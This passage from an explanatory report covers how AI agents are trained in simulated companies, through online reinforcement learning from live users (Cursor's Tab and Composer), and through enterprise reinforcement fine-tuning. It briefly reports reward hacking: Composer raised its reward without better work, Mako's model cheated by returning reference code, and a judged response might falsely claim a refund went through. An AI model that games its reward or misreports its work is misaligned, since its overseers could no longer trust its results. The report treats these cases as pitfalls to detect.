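| EnterpriseOps-Gym | HR, IT support, customer service, office tools | 1,150 tasks, 512 tools | Testing agents | 37.4% for the best model |
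| CRMArena-Pro | Salesforce | 8,560 tasks from 19 templates | Testing agents | – |
| TheAgentCompany | A software startup | 175 tasks | Testing agents | 24% for the best agent |
| AutomationBench | Business applications | 47 applications in the finance set | Testing agents | Best models below 10% |
| ITBench | Cloud systems with faults | 40 diagnosis problems in one set | Testing agents | – |
| SREGym | Cloud systems with faults | 90 problems | Testing agents | 27–61% diagnosed and fixed |
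| Corecraft | An online retailer | Over 2,500 records, 1,000 training tasks | Training | 25.4% before, 36.8% after |

The scores date from each system's release, and newer models do better on at least some of the systems. *EnterpriseOps-Gym-AA Benchmark*, which covers Artificial Analysis' own version of EnterpriseOps-Gym, lists a top score of 51.1%, for Claude Fable 5. Clark and colleagues say their next step is to turn SREGym into a training environment.

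### Whether gains carry over to the real system

Corecraft is the best-documented case of training in a simulated company. Mehta and colleagues at the data company Surge AI trained the open model GLM 4.6 for one pass over 1,000 tasks, with 16 rollouts per task, each in its own copy of the company. The model's pass rate on 150 tasks held back from training rose by 11.4 percentage points.

The model also improved on tests outside Corecraft. Its score rose by 7.4 points on simulated retail customer service (τ²-Bench Retail) and by 6.8 points on Toolathlon, which covers 32 applications. It also became more reliable on Toolathlon, passing 17.6% of tasks in all three runs, up from 9.3%.

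This suggests the model learned more than the layout of one fictional shop. But these were benchmarks too, and Mehta and colleagues didn't try the model at a real retailer. They also didn't train a second copy in a cruder environment, so we can't tell from the result how much the realism helped. The reward came from a language model that judged the agent's final response against a rubric. This is less direct than checking the database, because a response could say a refund had gone through when it hadn't.

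The bank Nubank uses a related method to choose between versions of its support agent. It simulates customers and the tools' answers without copying the systems behind those tools. *Screen Before You Serve* (Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues, 2026) first checked the simulator against four versions already in use, comparing 250 simulated conversations with 1,000 real ones for each. Versions that scored well in simulation also tended to score well with real customers, but four versions is a small sample.

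They then tried 29 configurations in more than 16,000 simulated conversations and tested the chosen model in a live experiment. The share of sessions that customers completed without asking for a person rose by 8.8 percentage points, with no significant change in satisfaction. In an earlier live test, an agent that the team had improved through simulation scored 36.7 points higher than its predecessor on a satisfaction scale from −100 to 100. But the new agent also handled a wider range of requests, so simulation may not account for the whole gain.

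Nubank used the simulator to choose prompts and models, not to train agents. Flaws in a simulator matter much more in training, because over thousands of updates an agent can learn to exploit a flaw that never affects a choice between 29 configurations. Apple did train agents on synthetic websites, and they improved on live sites, but those sites were public. No published experiment seems to have trained an agent in a copy of a company's internal systems and then tested it on the originals.

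A company with both a twin and a staging clone could train a model in the twin, then compare it with the untrained version on the clone, which runs the company's real code. This would partly test whether gains from the twin carry over to the real system, without any risk to customers. If the gain was much smaller on the clone than in the twin, the failed tasks would show which parts of the twin to fix.

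## Updating a deployed model from live use

A developer can also train a model in users' real surroundings rather than a copy of them. In online reinforcement learning, the developer releases a model, turns users' reactions into rewards, updates the weights, releases the new version and repeats the process. The tasks, tools, services and users are all real, so this method addresses all four parts of the mismatch. But the model's mistakes reach people who are trying to work, and the developer has to learn from whatever reactions those people happen to give.

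The most detailed public accounts come from Cursor, which first used the method on its autocomplete model, Tab, and later on its coding agent, Composer.

### Teaching autocomplete when to stay silent

Tab predicts a programmer's next edit and shows it as a suggestion, which the programmer accepts by pressing the Tab key. The model runs whenever someone types a character or moves the cursor, and it handles more than 400 million requests a day. In their September 2025 post *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain explain that even a perfect model couldn't always guess what comes next. For example, someone who has just started naming a new function could call it almost anything. A wrong guess is distracting, so in such cases Tab should show nothing.

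GitHub Copilot, an earlier coding assistant, used a separate filter to hide suggestions that scored below 15%. In 2022 Parth Thakkar found that the filter was a simple statistical model with 11 inputs, such as the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion. Cursor wanted Tab itself to stop producing bad suggestions, because the model already had a much richer representation of the code than such a filter.

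Suppose Cursor wants Tab to show a suggestion only if users would accept it at least 25% of the time. It can give a reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing the suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

| Chance of acceptance | Expected reward if shown | Reward for silence | Better choice |
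|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −0.15 | 0 | Silence |
| 25% | 0 | 0 | Either |
| 40% | +0.15 | 0 | Show it |
| 80% | +0.55 | 0 | Show it |

The same approach works for any threshold t, with rewards of 1 − t for acceptance and −t for rejection. The model does not need to be given the value of p, because it learns to distinguish the two kinds of situation by maximising this reward. Cursor's actual reward also accounts for the length of the suggestion and the chance to jump elsewhere in the code and suggest more there.

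### The policy gradient

To raise the average reward, the training program needs to know which way to change the weights. The difficulty is that the reward depends on a person, and no formula describes how that person decides. The policy gradient gets around this:

∇J = E[R(s, a) · ∇ log π(a | s)]

Here s is the state of the user's code, a is the model's action (a particular suggestion or silence), R is the reward, and J is the average reward. ∇ is the change in the weights that raises a quantity fastest, and E is the average over many requests. For each action, the program finds the weight change that would make that action more likely and multiplies it by the reward the action earned. Averaging the results gives an update that makes good actions more likely and bad ones less likely.

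The formula comes from differentiating the average reward, which in a given state is the sum of π(a | s) · R(s, a) over all possible actions. The weights affect only the probabilities π, so the gradient is the sum of ∇π(a | s) · R(s, a). Since ∇π equals π · ∇ log π, this sum is the average of R(s, a) · ∇ log π(a | s) over the actions the model takes. The program can therefore estimate it from a log of suggestions and reactions, without a model of the user.

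For example, suppose Tab shows a certain kind of suggestion in half of the cases where it could, and users accept 10% of those it shows. In 1,000 cases, it shows 500 suggestions, of which users accept 50 and reject 450. The rewards add up to

50 × 0.75 − 450 × 0.25 = −75

The total is negative, so the update makes Tab show this kind of suggestion less often. If users had accepted 40%, the total would have been +75 and Tab would have shown it more often.

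With this simple reward, the model learns nothing from staying silent, because the reward for silence is always 0. If Tab shows a kind of suggestion only once in 1,000 cases, it will rarely get feedback showing that users have started to want that kind. A model trained this way can therefore learn to stay silent more easily than it can learn to make those suggestions again.

### Why the data has to be fresh

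The average in the formula covers actions chosen by the current model. After an update, the log contains actions chosen by the previous one. Suppose the update in the example cuts the share of cases in which Tab shows the suggestion from 50% to 10%. In the next 1,000 cases, it would show 100 suggestions and earn

10 × 0.75 − 90 × 0.25 = −15

If the program reused the old log instead, it would apply the old total of −75, which is five times too large. Repeating this error enough times would suppress suggestions far more than is useful.

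A developer can correct for this by weighting each old record by the action's probability under the new model divided by its probability under the old one, here 0.1/0.5, or one fifth. This works well for a single choice but badly for long sessions, because the ratios multiply. If the new model is 1% more likely to produce each of 1,000 tokens, the session's weight is 1.01¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 21,000, so a few sessions can dominate the update. Weighting also can't show what users would think of suggestions the old model never made.

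Cursor therefore releases each new version quickly and collects new reactions to it. In September 2025, it took 1.5 to 2 hours to release a checkpoint and gather the data for the next step. If requests arrived evenly through the day, Tab would receive about 25 to 33 million in that time, although it doesn't show a suggestion for every request.

### What Tab gained

The new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted the ones it made at a 28% higher rate. For the same number of requests, the number of accepted suggestions therefore hardly changed:

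0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01

The main benefit is that users have fewer suggestions to reject. The size of the reduction depends on the original accept rate, which Cursor hasn't published. If users accepted 25% of suggestions before, rejections fell from 75 to about 54 for every 100 suggestions the old model showed, a drop of 28%.

Withholding suggestions could explain nearly the whole change. If Tab had dropped 21% of its suggestions, all of which users would have rejected, its accept rate would have risen by about 27% (1/0.79 ≈ 1.27), which is close to the reported rise. Tab may also have withheld some good suggestions and made up for them with better ones elsewhere. The two published percentages are consistent with either explanation. Tencent's completion model showed a similar pattern, with a much larger rise in its accept rate than in the share of code it wrote.

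### From a keystroke to a session

Tab users clearly accept or reject a short suggestion within seconds. An agent's session can include dozens of tool calls and edits, and few users say whether they liked the result. Robinson (2026) says in *Recursive Model Improvement* that agents now bring in the vast majority of Cursor's revenue, so the company has good reason to make the method work for agents too.

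In March 2026, Cursor described how it updates Composer from live use. Suppose a user asks Composer to stop an app from sending the same email twice, and Composer edits two files. The editor records what the user does next. It counts in the agent's favour if the edits stay in the codebase and the user moves on to another task, and against the agent if the user replies that the emails have now stopped altogether. Cursor hasn't published the exact reward, but Cassano, the research lead for Composer 2, told Sequoia Capital that the company looks for signs of whether a user was happy or sad about the model's output.

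Cursor collects billions of tokens from such sessions, turns the reactions into rewards and uses them to update all the model's weights. The new checkpoint then has to pass a set of tests, including CursorBench, that check for significant regressions. If it passes, Cursor releases it through Auto, the setting that lets Cursor choose the model for the user. The cycle takes about five hours, so Cursor can release several new versions in a day.

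The policy gradient for an agent adds up the contributions of all its actions:

∇J = E[R · Σᵢ ∇ log π(aᵢ | everything before aᵢ)]

Every action in the session receives the same reward. A complaint about the emails therefore also counts against the sensible file search that came before the faulty edit. Such errors cancel out only over many sessions, and agents produce fewer rewards than autocomplete does. If a session averages 100,000 tokens, five billion tokens contain only 50,000 sessions.

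### One attempt per request

In simulation, the training program compares several attempts at the same task. Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks, which supplied infrastructure for training Composer 2, gives 16 or 128 attempts as examples. A live user makes a request once and gets one response. GRPO doesn't work in this case because there is no other response to compare it with.

Suppose half of all requests are easy and half are hard, and the agent satisfies the user on 90% of the easy ones and 20% of the hard ones. A success earns a reward of 1 and a failure earns 0. Training usually subtracts a baseline from the reward, so that only better-than-expected results make the model more likely to repeat what it did.

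| Result | Compared with the same task | Compared with all requests |
|---|---|---|
| Success on an easy request | +0.10 | +0.45 |
| Failure on an easy request | −0.90 | −0.55 |
| Success on a hard request | +0.80 | +0.45 |
| Failure on a hard request | −0.20 | −0.55 |

With many attempts at each task, the baseline is that task's own success rate, 0.9 or 0.2. With live data, the simplest baseline is the average over all requests, 0.55. Training then gives a routine success on an easy request as much credit as a rare success on a hard one. In this example, about half of the variance in the rewards comes from the difficulty of the request, and the rest from how well the agent did compared with its usual performance on that request.

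Subtracting the overall average makes each update much noisier, though it doesn't push training in the wrong direction, because the errors cancel out over enough requests. Users add more noise, since some complain about everything and others never reply. The error in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of sessions, so halving the noise takes four times as many sessions. Jackson and colleagues confirm that Composer's live training needs large batches to make progress, even with data from the current model.

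A developer could reduce the noise by training a second model to predict how each request will turn out and using that prediction as the baseline. The second model would have to predict well, though, and it would need retraining as the agent improved.

RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* (2025) describes an open reproduction of Tab's training without such a predictor. RLinf is a software framework for reinforcement learning. Its developers used a version of PPO, an algorithm that limits how far each update can move the model, so that a few lucky or unlucky results can't do much harm to it. They also modified Continue, an open-source coding assistant, to report a rejection whenever the user made another edit or let ten seconds pass without accepting a suggestion.

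The researchers didn't have enough users for a live trial, so they had a language model score each completion from 0 to 10. A Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, trained on about 3,000 Python examples, improved from 4.5 to 6.9 on held-out code. A model from the same family with 32 billion parameters scored 6.5 without this training. This shows that learning from one response per request can work, but it is much weaker evidence about live use, because the model judge was probably more consistent than thousands of programmers would be. The small model may also have learned what this judge scores highly, which the larger models had no chance to do.

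### Why simulation still comes first

Live training also makes poor use of expensive hardware. During Composer 2's simulated training, rollouts continued while the weights changed, and a step took between 5 and 15 minutes, which allows roughly 100 to 290 updates a day. Composer's live loop keeps its data almost entirely on-policy, so after each update the training processors sit idle while users try the new version. Each cycle takes five hours, so the model gets four or five updates a day. Cassano calls the method "pretty inefficient" for this reason and says each update has to be very large.

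Failures in live use also do more harm, so the developer can't let a deployed agent try strange approaches to see what happens. And if the model is poor, people stop using it and no longer provide feedback.

Cassano sees live training as a way to improve a model that is already good. Composer first learns to reason and call tools in simulation, and live training begins only once Cursor would be happy to ship the model without it. Dzhulgakov compares the live stage to a cherry on top of the cake, and Cassano hopes it will one day contribute more.

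### What Composer gained

Cursor reports one set of results, from an A/B test of Composer 1.5 among Auto users. An A/B test gives two versions of a product to different users over the same period and compares the outcomes.

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Agent's edit persists in the codebase | +2.28% |
| User sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Latency | −10.3% |

All three changes are improvements. If they are relative changes, as the figure for latency must be, the first two are fairly small. Cursor hasn't published the starting rates, but as an illustration, if 60% of edits persisted before, about 61.4% would have persisted afterwards. If 20% of replies expressed dissatisfaction before, the new share would be about 19.4%.

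It also hasn't said how many users took part, how long the test ran, how long an edit had to survive to count as persistent, or how many updates separated the two versions. It gives no error bars, so an outsider can't tell how much of the 2.28% could be chance. *A Better Spur Should Start From Each Objective* (2026) reports its results more fully. In a two-week test on 10% of a shopping service's traffic, a newly trained model raised the number of active users by 1.99%. The 95% confidence interval was about 0.7% to 3.3%, so the true effect could plausibly be a third of the estimate.

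The measures also probably resemble the reward that Composer was trained on, so some improvement in them is what one would expect. They are reasonable measures of what users want, but an edit can persist because nobody checked it. An independent review of the code from both versions, by people who didn't know which version wrote it, would be stronger evidence. (Composer also found ways to raise its reward without doing better work.)

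The most useful missing number is the improvement that the same effort would have produced offline. Cursor says that it scaled up conventional reinforcement learning more than twentyfold from the first Composer to make Composer 1.5. A few more days of that training might have produced the same 2% improvement, a larger one, or none.

A fair test would start with three copies of one checkpoint. Cursor would train the first with the live loop, the second in simulation with the same amount of compute, and the third on the same number of live sessions as the first, all recorded from the original checkpoint with no new releases in between. Comparing the first and second copies would show whether live training is worth doing instead of simulation, and comparing the first and third would show how much the constant releases add.

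### How many users a test needs

The size of a test that can reliably detect a 2% change depends on the starting rate. For a change from p₁ to p₂, each group needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

observations. The 1.96 sets the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real change of this size.

Two figures from other groups of users suggest plausible starting rates. In SWE-chat, 59% of agents' code survived into commits, and the Qwen Team's judge classified 20% of user replies as negative. The table uses these rates, with the first rounded to 60%, and a more favourable rate for each measure.

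| Measure | Before | After a 2% relative change | Observations per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit persists | 60% | 61.2% | 26,000 |
| Edit persists | 90% | 91.8% | 4,000 |
| Dissatisfied reply | 20% | 19.6% | 156,000 |
| Dissatisfied reply | 10% | 9.8% | 350,000 |

Complaints need a much larger sample because they are rarer, so a 2% relative change in them is a smaller absolute change.

These numbers are for independent observations, but edits from the same user tend to have similar outcomes. If each user contributes m edits and the correlation between them is ρ, the required number grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With 20 edits per user and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 2.9. The requirement in the first row then rises to about 75,000 edits per group, from about 3,800 users.

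A product as popular as Cursor can easily reach that number, so a real 2.28% improvement would have been detectable. A smaller company may not be able to run the same test. With 500 users in each group and the same correlation, even an unlimited number of edits would provide only as much information as 5,000 independent ones, because each additional edit from the same user adds less. The company could instead give each user both versions in turn, which removes much of the variation between users, or look for larger effects.

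Even Cursor can't check each update this way. Suppose 50 equal updates together produced a 2% improvement, so that each contributed 0.04%. Detecting one of them would take 2,500 times as much data as detecting the total, or about 65 million edits in each group. The regression tests aren't precise enough either. On a suite of 400 tasks with a 60% pass rate, the score has a standard error of about 2.4 points. They can catch a badly broken checkpoint but would miss a decline of a fraction of a point, and several such declines could add up over a week. Cursor can detect the accumulated decline by comparing the latest version with one from weeks earlier.

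### When tasks take longer than the training cycle

In March 2026, most of Composer's users reacted to an edit within an hour, well within a five-hour update cycle. But agents increasingly work in the background for hours before they report back. A six-hour job started on one checkpoint can't finish before the next one is due.

If Cursor trained only on the sessions that had finished by the end of each cycle, it would leave out the longest jobs, and the model would learn mostly from short ones. It could add the long sessions to a later batch, but they would be off-policy because an older version of the model had produced them. Or it could lengthen the cycle and make fewer updates, as Cassano expects to do. Cursor was shortening its cycles while it looked for stable training settings, and will have to extend them again as Composer takes on longer work.

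Long tasks also produce fewer reactions. A programmer might review 40 small edits a day but only two or three finished features. Jackson and colleagues expect the reactions to finished features to be clearer, since the user judges a complete result instead of one edit. However, each reaction covers many more actions. A developer could partly compensate with intermediate signals, such as test results, although these measure progress less directly than the user's final verdict.

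Some consequences of a model's actions take longer to appear than any practical update cycle. A database change that looks fine at first may cause an outage two weeks later, when the model that made it has been replaced dozens of times. Live training rewards what users notice soon, so feedback on delayed effects would have to come from slower checks, such as later bug reports.

### Live updating outside coding

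Most companies release a new model every few months and train it on fixed datasets or the work of paid labellers, according to the September 2025 post on Tab. Public reports of language agents that learn continuously from real users are still rare. OpenClaw-RL updates an agent during use, but its published comparison used simulated users. Online shops and sales teams have more experience with frequent updates, and some publish controlled tests.

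*AIGQ* (2026) describes a system that suggests search queries on the home page of Taobao, a Chinese shopping site. Its developers ran a ten-day A/B test of daily reinforcement learning updates based on which suggestions shoppers clicked. The version with daily updates had a consistently higher click-through rate. This test compares the system with and without the updates, which is close to the comparison missing for Composer. In a separate 30-day test, the whole system led to 10.3% more orders, but that gain also includes the effect of the rest of the design.

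Daily updates may help more in shopping than in coding. What people want to buy changes with the weather, holidays and fashion, so a model can gain just by keeping up with those changes. How programmers like bugs fixed probably changes more slowly. Query recommendation is also more like Tab than Composer, because a click arrives within seconds and concerns a single short suggestion.

*SalesLoop* (2026) deals with slower feedback. It uses online reinforcement learning to rank potential customers for sales staff who sell expensive durable goods. In a 160-day test, sales rose by 4.7% in one province (p = 0.047, just under the usual 0.05 threshold) and 8.7% in another (p = 0.002). The province with the smaller gain also had a longer warm-up before feedback began to affect the rankings. Each salesperson closed only about two additional sales over the test, so a much shorter trial could easily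 have missed the effect.

Both examples suggest that live updating can produce real gains when a click or a sale gives a clear result, but neither involves an agent that takes dozens of steps before the user reacts.

### A slower way to use the same feedback

User feedback can also improve a model indirectly, by shaping the tasks it trains on. Robinson's mid-2026 talk describes an outer loop in which Cursor collects ratings, comments and A/B results, groups them by type of weakness, and builds new tests and harder training tasks to target those weaknesses. An inner loop then trains the model on those tasks in simulation.

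For example, if users complained that the agent misdiagnosed outages, Cursor could build tasks from past incidents, using the logs, chat messages and documents its engineers had at the time. It could then have the model attempt each incident many times and train it by comparing the attempts. This avoids most of the noise in live rewards and keeps failed experiments away from customers. But it takes longer and reintroduces the differences between simulated and real work that live training avoids. It also depends on staff noticing the problem and describing it correctly, while live rewards can reflect patterns nobody has identified.

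The two approaches can work together. The direct loop suits behaviour that is frequent and quick to judge, such as how much the agent explains or how readily it edits extra files. The outer loop is better for rare and serious failures, because a live batch may contain only a few of them.

### Since the SpaceX acquisition

Cursor hasn't published new results from its live loop since SpaceX bought the company, and it isn't clear whether the loop now trains the Grok models. When the purchase closed in August 2026, Cursor (2026) wrote about access to far more computing power and stronger, cheaper models, but not about live updating. The site's menu then listed both Grok and Composer. By November, the menu on Cursor's home page, *AI Coding Agent for Building Ambitious Software*, listed Grok but not Composer.

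*Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports that the product has a new name but keeps the harness that made it popular. Cursor's means of collecting reactions may therefore still be in place. However, The Information's *Cursor Staff Investigated Whether Confidential Data Reached SpaceX for AI Training* covers one internal inquiry into its handling of data.

More computing power would help simulated training more than live training. Cursor could use it to run many more simulated rollouts at once, but the live loop would still have to wait for people to read the agent's work and react.

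## Fine-tuning an agent for one customer inside its own systems

Live updating fits a model to everyone who uses a product, but one company's work can be very different from the average user's. The company's code may depend on libraries that no outsider has seen. The company also has its own rules and internal tools, and often only its staff can judge whether a result is right.

The food-delivery company DoorDash uses AI to turn restaurants' photos and PDFs of menus into structured listings, but its existing system could not handle messy menus. *Automating Merchant Onboarding at DoorDash* (2026), by Applied Compute, which helped train a new model, reports that even DoorDash's experts disagreed about how to structure a menu but found it much easier to agree on whether a finished menu was correct.

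Reinforcement fine-tuning suits such cases because it needs a judgement of each result rather than a perfect example to copy. It trains an existing model further by reinforcement learning, using tasks and a grader (the verifier) that the customer chooses. In *Fine Tuning the Enterprise*, Zi and Hang describe the version they work on at OpenAI. They advise companies to measure the unmodified model first, then improve the prompts and tools, and change the weights only if that isn't enough.

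### Choosing tasks that the model sometimes solves

OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning*, a guide for customers, recommends starting with several dozen to a few hundred examples that resemble real requests and that the model already gets right some of the time.

The service compares several answers to each prompt, so a task teaches nothing if they all pass or all fail. For a task with success rate p, a group of n independent attempts contains both passes and failures with probability

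1 − pⁿ − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Success rate | Mixed results in 8 attempts | Mixed results in 32 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 1% | 8% | 28% |
| 10% | 57% | 97% |
| 50% | 99% | Almost 100% |
| 90% | 57% | 97% |
| 99% | 8% | 28% |
| 100% | 0% | 0% |

More attempts help with hard tasks but not impossible ones, and here they cost four times as much. If the model always fails 40 of a company's 100 tasks and always passes another 30, then 70% of the rollouts are wasted.

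Rare results also carry more information. Goel and Li (2026), in *Speeding up RL with high-leverage samples*, show that at a success rate of p, the average push from a success is proportional to 1/p and from a failure to 1/(1 − p). At a success rate of 10%, a success therefore pushes nine times as hard as a failure. Averaging n samples reduces noise only by a factor of √n, so if both kinds of rollout are equally noisy, it takes 9², or 81, failures to match one success.

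Before their experiments, Goel and Li gave the model four attempts at each maths problem and removed the problems it solved every time or never. A company with few tasks should be more careful with this filter, because it would discard many useful tasks. A model with a 10% chance of solving a task fails all four attempts 66% of the time.

### Writing the grader

OpenAI's guide gives the example of a model that answers security questions about a fictional company. The model has to choose "yes", "no" or "needs review" and explain its choice. A text comparison checks the label, another model scores the explanation from 0 to 1, and the reward is

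0.5 × label + 0.5 × explanation

A correct label with a half-right explanation scores 0.75. The guide also warns against tasks that reward lucky guesses, though its own example does so to some extent, since a random choice among three labels is right a third of the time.

*Agent Reinforcement Fine Tuning* (Hang and Zhou, 2025) recommends giving partial credit, which can help a model improve gradually. But Cosine, one of Hang and Zhou's customers, found that partial credit led its coding agent to work on style and tone. Cosine began rewarding the agent only if its code passed the tests, and counted style and self-checking only after that. Successes then became rare, so Cosine needed larger batches and more computing power to find enough of them.

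Another customer, Mako, trained a model to write fast code for graphics processors. Its team read the rollouts and found seven ways the model was cheating, such as returning the reference code it was supposed to improve. Microsoft's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* treats a widening gap between training and validation rewards as a sign of such cheating. But a trick that works on every task will raise both rewards. *Custom reward functions for multi-turn reinforcement learning with Amazon Nova Forge* (2026) warns that the curves can look healthy while a faulty reward teaches the model the wrong thing.

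A grader can also encode one team's habits. For its agent Devin, Cognition rewarded a model for choosing the files that users later edited. The model lost reward for choosing a different set of files, even if editing those would have fixed the problem just as well. OpenAI's guide suggests checking whether experts working independently reach the same answer. It would make sense to include experts from a team that didn't write the grader.

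### A reward that follows the product

Cognition's bug finder, SWE-check, runs inside its Windsurf editor when a developer asks for a quick review. Applied Compute's *Unlocking Real-Time Bug Detection at Cognition* (2026) describes a reward based on precision P, the share of reported bugs that are real, and recall R, the share of real bugs that the model reports. The usual way to combine them is

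F = (1 + β²)PR / (β²P + R)

With β = 1, precision and recall count equally, and staff who tried the model got many false alarms. The team therefore lowered β to 0.5, which favours precision.

The team wanted to raise the F computed from average precision and recall, but averaging F over separate attempts gives a different number. It solved this by using a linear approximation of F near the model's starting point as the reward. If precision and recall both start at 0.5 (an invented value), the reward becomes 0.8P + 0.2R, so a gain in precision raises it four times as much as an equal gain in recall.

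SWE-check also had to be fast. In 538 recorded uses of an early version, developers moved on within ten seconds about 60% of the time. The team added a training penalty for slowness, which grew with the share of users who would already have left. When the team applied this penalty from the start, the model learned to answer quickly but missed real bugs, so the team trained it first to find bugs and then to answer quickly.

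The team trained the model in a replica of Windsurf's harness, using public code instead of customers' code. Staff then noticed false alarms that the model could have avoided by looking up a variable's definition. The team added a tool for looking up definitions to the product and the training environment, then retrained the model.

### Connecting private tools

In Agent RFT, OpenAI's version of reinforcement fine-tuning for agents, the model stays on OpenAI's servers and calls the customer's tools through public internet addresses. Each call includes an identifier for its rollout, which the customer's system can use to keep rollouts separate and to give the grader a record of the whole rollout. Cognition started a separate virtual machine for each of Devin's rollouts so that one couldn't alter another's files.

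If a tool could do damage, the customer needs a working copy of it or a simpler mock. Hang considers mocks useful for teaching a model to write valid calls, but much less useful when the model has to reason about what a real knowledge base returns.

Amazon's Nova Forge lets customers keep more of the process in their own environment. According to AWS's *Reinforcement Learning*, they can run their own reward functions there and use their own software to coordinate multi-turn conversations. But the grader and tools still exchange text with a model on Amazon's servers, so a company that wants to keep whole rollouts inside its network has to run the model there too.

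### Testing, release and retraining

Zi and Hang tested Agent RFT on questions about financial reports. The agent had to find the right document among 2,800, using at most ten calls to search, list or open files. Over about 50 training steps, its reward on validation questions rose from 0.53 to 0.65, and the agent used fewer tokens and tool calls.

A customer also needs a final test set that isn't used to choose the checkpoint, because picking the best of several scores exaggerates the gain. Scores on small test sets are unreliable too. With 100 tasks and a 60% pass rate, the standard error is about five points, as large as some of the gains customers report.

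DoorDash tested its model more thoroughly than most. Human reviewers graded the output, then DoorDash ran an A/B test on a large sample of production menus. The share of low-quality menus was roughly 30% lower with the model than with the existing system. DoorDash hasn't published the starting rate, but if 10% of menus were poor before, 7% would have been poor afterwards. It now uses the model for all its US menus and plans to train on later corrections.

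### Who sees the data and holds the weights

With a hosted service, the provider trains and runs the model. OpenAI's customers upload their tasks and can use the trained model only through OpenAI's service. When OpenAI launched the method for o4-mini, it offered a 50% discount to customers who shared their datasets to help improve future models, according to its *Fine-tuning updates*.

OpenAI is closing this platform. It stopped accepting new fine-tuning customers in May 2026, and active customers can't start new jobs after 6 January 2027. Tuned models will stop working when their base models are shut down. OpenAI's *Deprecations* sets a shutdown date of 23 October 2026 for o4-mini, and GPT-5 is due to follow on 11 December. Microsoft (2026) made reinforcement fine-tuning of GPT-5 generally available on its cloud in May, but only by invitation.

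Amazon's Bedrock offers reinforcement fine-tuning of finished models, while its Nova Forge also lets customers start from earlier checkpoints and mix their data with Amazon's, according to AWS's *Amazon Nova Forge* (2025). The resulting model is private to the customer's account, but Info-Tech Research Group notes that it runs only on Bedrock.

A second arrangement gives each customer a small set of adapter weights. The common method is LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which leaves a weight matrix W fixed and learns two thin matrices:

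W′ = W + BA

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. With B of size 4,096 × 16 and A of size 16 × 4,096, the adapter contains about 131,000 numbers, 0.8% as many as W. A provider can keep one copy of the base model in memory and apply a different adapter for each customer.

Thinking Machines' service Tinker uses LoRA and runs on the company's own clusters (SiliconANGLE, 2025). Customers can download their tuned checkpoints and run them elsewhere, and the company has promised not to train its own models on their data, according to Enterprise DNA. Downloading is more useful when the base model is open, because a LoRA adapter doesn't work without the model it modifies.

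In the third arrangement, training happens entirely on the customer's machines. This suits the hedge funds that VentureBeat describes as clients of Mistral Forge, because they keep their private programming languages off outside clouds. Mistral helped one fund write its own benchmarks and train a model to do better on them. Mistral charges licence fees. It can also send its scientists to work with a customer, so outsiders may still see some of the data.

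| Arrangement | Who can see the training data | Who holds the tuned weights |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's hosted service | OpenAI | OpenAI |
| Nova Forge | Amazon's systems process it | Amazon hosts them in the customer's private account |
| Adapters on Tinker | Thinking Machines' systems process it | The customer can download them |
| Customer's own machines | The customer and any supplier it admits | The customer, subject to the base model's licence |

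Wherever the weights are, they may reveal some of the data that went into them.

### What customers have gained

Most published results come from companies that sell the training.

| Case | Compared with | Training data | Result | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cognition, choosing files to edit | Untuned model | About 100 examples, then 1,000 | 5 points better, then 10 | Hang and Zhou |
| Research agent for code review | GPT-5 | About 1,000 questions from 8 repositories | 6% better | Hang and Zhou |
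| Mako, code for graphics processors | Best earlier result | About 100 prompts | 72% better, taking the best of three attempts | Hang and Zhou |
| Ambience, medical billing codes | Untuned model | Not given | 5 points better and 18% faster | Zi and Hang |
| DoorDash, menus | Existing AI system | Not given | About 30% fewer low-quality menus | Applied Compute |
| Cognition, SWE-check | Claude Opus 4.6 | Not given | 10 times faster | Applied Compute |

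DoorDash's result is the strongest evidence here because people graded both systems' work on real menus. The other results would be easier to judge if we knew their starting scores and what the same effort on prompts and tools would have achieved. Mako's figure also includes the gain from picking the best of three attempts, a technique an untuned model could also use.

Jesson's *Is OpenAI's Reinforcement Fine-Tuning (RFT) Worth It?*, an outside test of the service on three tasks, found more mixed results. The tuned o4-mini got better at command-line work after training on only two conversations, at a cost of $169. But on simulated retail customer service, it did worse than before.

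Reinforcement fine-tuning on ten examples cost $65 and made the model better at extracting names from text. Supervised fine-tuning on 127 examples cost 41 cents and did better, though the comparison isn't exact because the supervised runs used a different base model, GPT-4.1 mini. Still, a company that already has correct answers to train on should probably try supervised fine-tuning first.

Public code benchmarks are also easier to collect than a company's own tasks. At the yield SessionFarmer achieved on one company's sessions, collecting 100 tasks would take around 670 sessions, and more if tasks that the model always or never solves were removed.

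### Prompts and retrieved documents

A company can often adapt an agent without changing its weights, by giving it written instructions and letting it retrieve internal documents. If the refund policy changes, staff can edit one page and the agent will use the new rule in its next session. The company can also restrict retrieval by user, so that only the payroll team sees salary records, for example. Knowledge trained into the weights is harder to update, and anyone who can use the model may be able to access it.

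Retrieval works less well when the agent needs a skill it lacks. The software company C3 AI defines data using an internal system that doesn't appear in public training data. *What I learned from companies training their own models* (Lorica, 2026) reports that retrieval alone produced an 11% pass rate on C3's coding test. Leading models running as agents with tools reached about 60%, but took roughly two minutes per response. Training could in principle save the agent from having to work out the system again in every session.

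Training and retrieval also work together. In OpenAI's test on financial reports, the model learned how to search the documents, and the facts stayed in them. This seems a good division for most companies, since the figures in a report go out of date sooner than the skill of searching for them. Training may add little for a simple personal preference. In the OpenClaw-RL experiment, stored notes adapted separate agents as quickly as training did.

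### Losing general ability and falling behind

Thomson Reuters, which sells legal and tax information, first tried fairly simple LoRA tuning. Lorica reports that the model improved on the target tasks but lost some of its other abilities. Thomson Reuters then moved to a much larger effort, continuing the pretraining of an open model on the company's own data and then training it in several more stages.

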